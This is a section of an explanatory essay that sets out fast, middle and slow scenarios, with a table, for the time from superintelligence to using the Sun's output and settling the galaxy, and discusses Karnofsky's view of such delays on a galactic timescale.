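### Three illustrative scenarios

The three scenarios below add up the stages, using round numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. They put superintelligence in 2030, 2045 or 2150, then allow 4, 44 or 1,000 years for the 44 doublings needed to use the Sun's whole output. Settling the galaxy takes another 85,000, 850,000 or 8.5 million years. The shortest time is for probes that fly non-stop at 0.9 of light speed. The other two are for probes that fly at 0.1 of light speed and stop every ten light-years, for 10 and 1,000 years respectively.

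| Milestone | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 2030 | 2045 | 2150 |
| Energy supply has doubled eight times, ample for one slow starship | 2031 | 2053 | About 2330 |
| Use of the Sun's whole output | 2034 | 2089 | 3150 |
| Settled galaxy | Year 87,000 | Year 852,000 | Year 8.5 million |
| One question and answer between opposite edges of the galaxy | Year 287,000 | Year 1.05 million | Year 8.7 million |

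The fast column is probably too fast even if superintelligence arrives in 2030. It requires industry to double every month from the start, but Binder estimated that doubling would take four to eight months with existing techniques. He expects the first doublings to take extra years, which alone would roughly double the time from superintelligence to use of the Sun's output.

In the fast and middle columns, most of the wait for a starship's energy supply is the time until superintelligence arrives. In the slow column, industrial growth takes longer than research, accounting for 182 of the 306 years from now. To reach use of the Sun's whole output, growth takes half the time in the fast column, 70% in the middle one and almost 90% in the slow one.

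Travel accounts for more than 99.98% of the time to a settled galaxy in all three columns. If superintelligence arrived in 2150 but growth and travel were as quick as in the fast column, the galaxy would be settled around the year 87,150. That is more than 760,000 years sooner than in the middle scenario, even though superintelligence arrives a century earlier there. With fast probes, integrating the galaxy would take longer than settling it, because a single question and its answer would take 200,000 years, and that exchange would be only a first step towards a shared mind.

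Simple addition understates the importance of industry, though, because probes have to rebuild it at every star. If industry doubles once a year, as in the middle scenario, each stop lasts about 40 years rather than 10, and settlement takes about 1.1 million years. The slow column's 1,000-year stops fit its industrial growth much better.

### Delay on the galaxy's timescale

Karnofsky imagines a conservative critic who thinks the technology for galactic settlement will take 500 years to develop, and a more extreme one who expects civilisations to rise and fall for 100,000 years first. Both delays are too short to see on his chart of the galaxy's history.

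On a chart 1,500 pixels wide covering 15 billion years, each pixel would represent ten million years. The whole slow scenario, from today's AI to a settled galaxy, would fit inside one pixel. Even settlement at the speed of existing spacecraft would fill only about 140 pixels, roughly a tenth of the chart. But Newman and Sagan's slowest settlers could take as long as the galaxy has existed, which would fill most of the chart.

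Karnofsky grants that a longer delay makes the matter less urgent for people alive now. A delay of 500 years is short on a galactic timescale but spans about twenty human generations. He separates delay from the possibility that settlement never happens, which he puts at more than 50%. Settlement might prove impossible, nobody might want it, or humanity might destroy itself and leave no intelligent machines behind.
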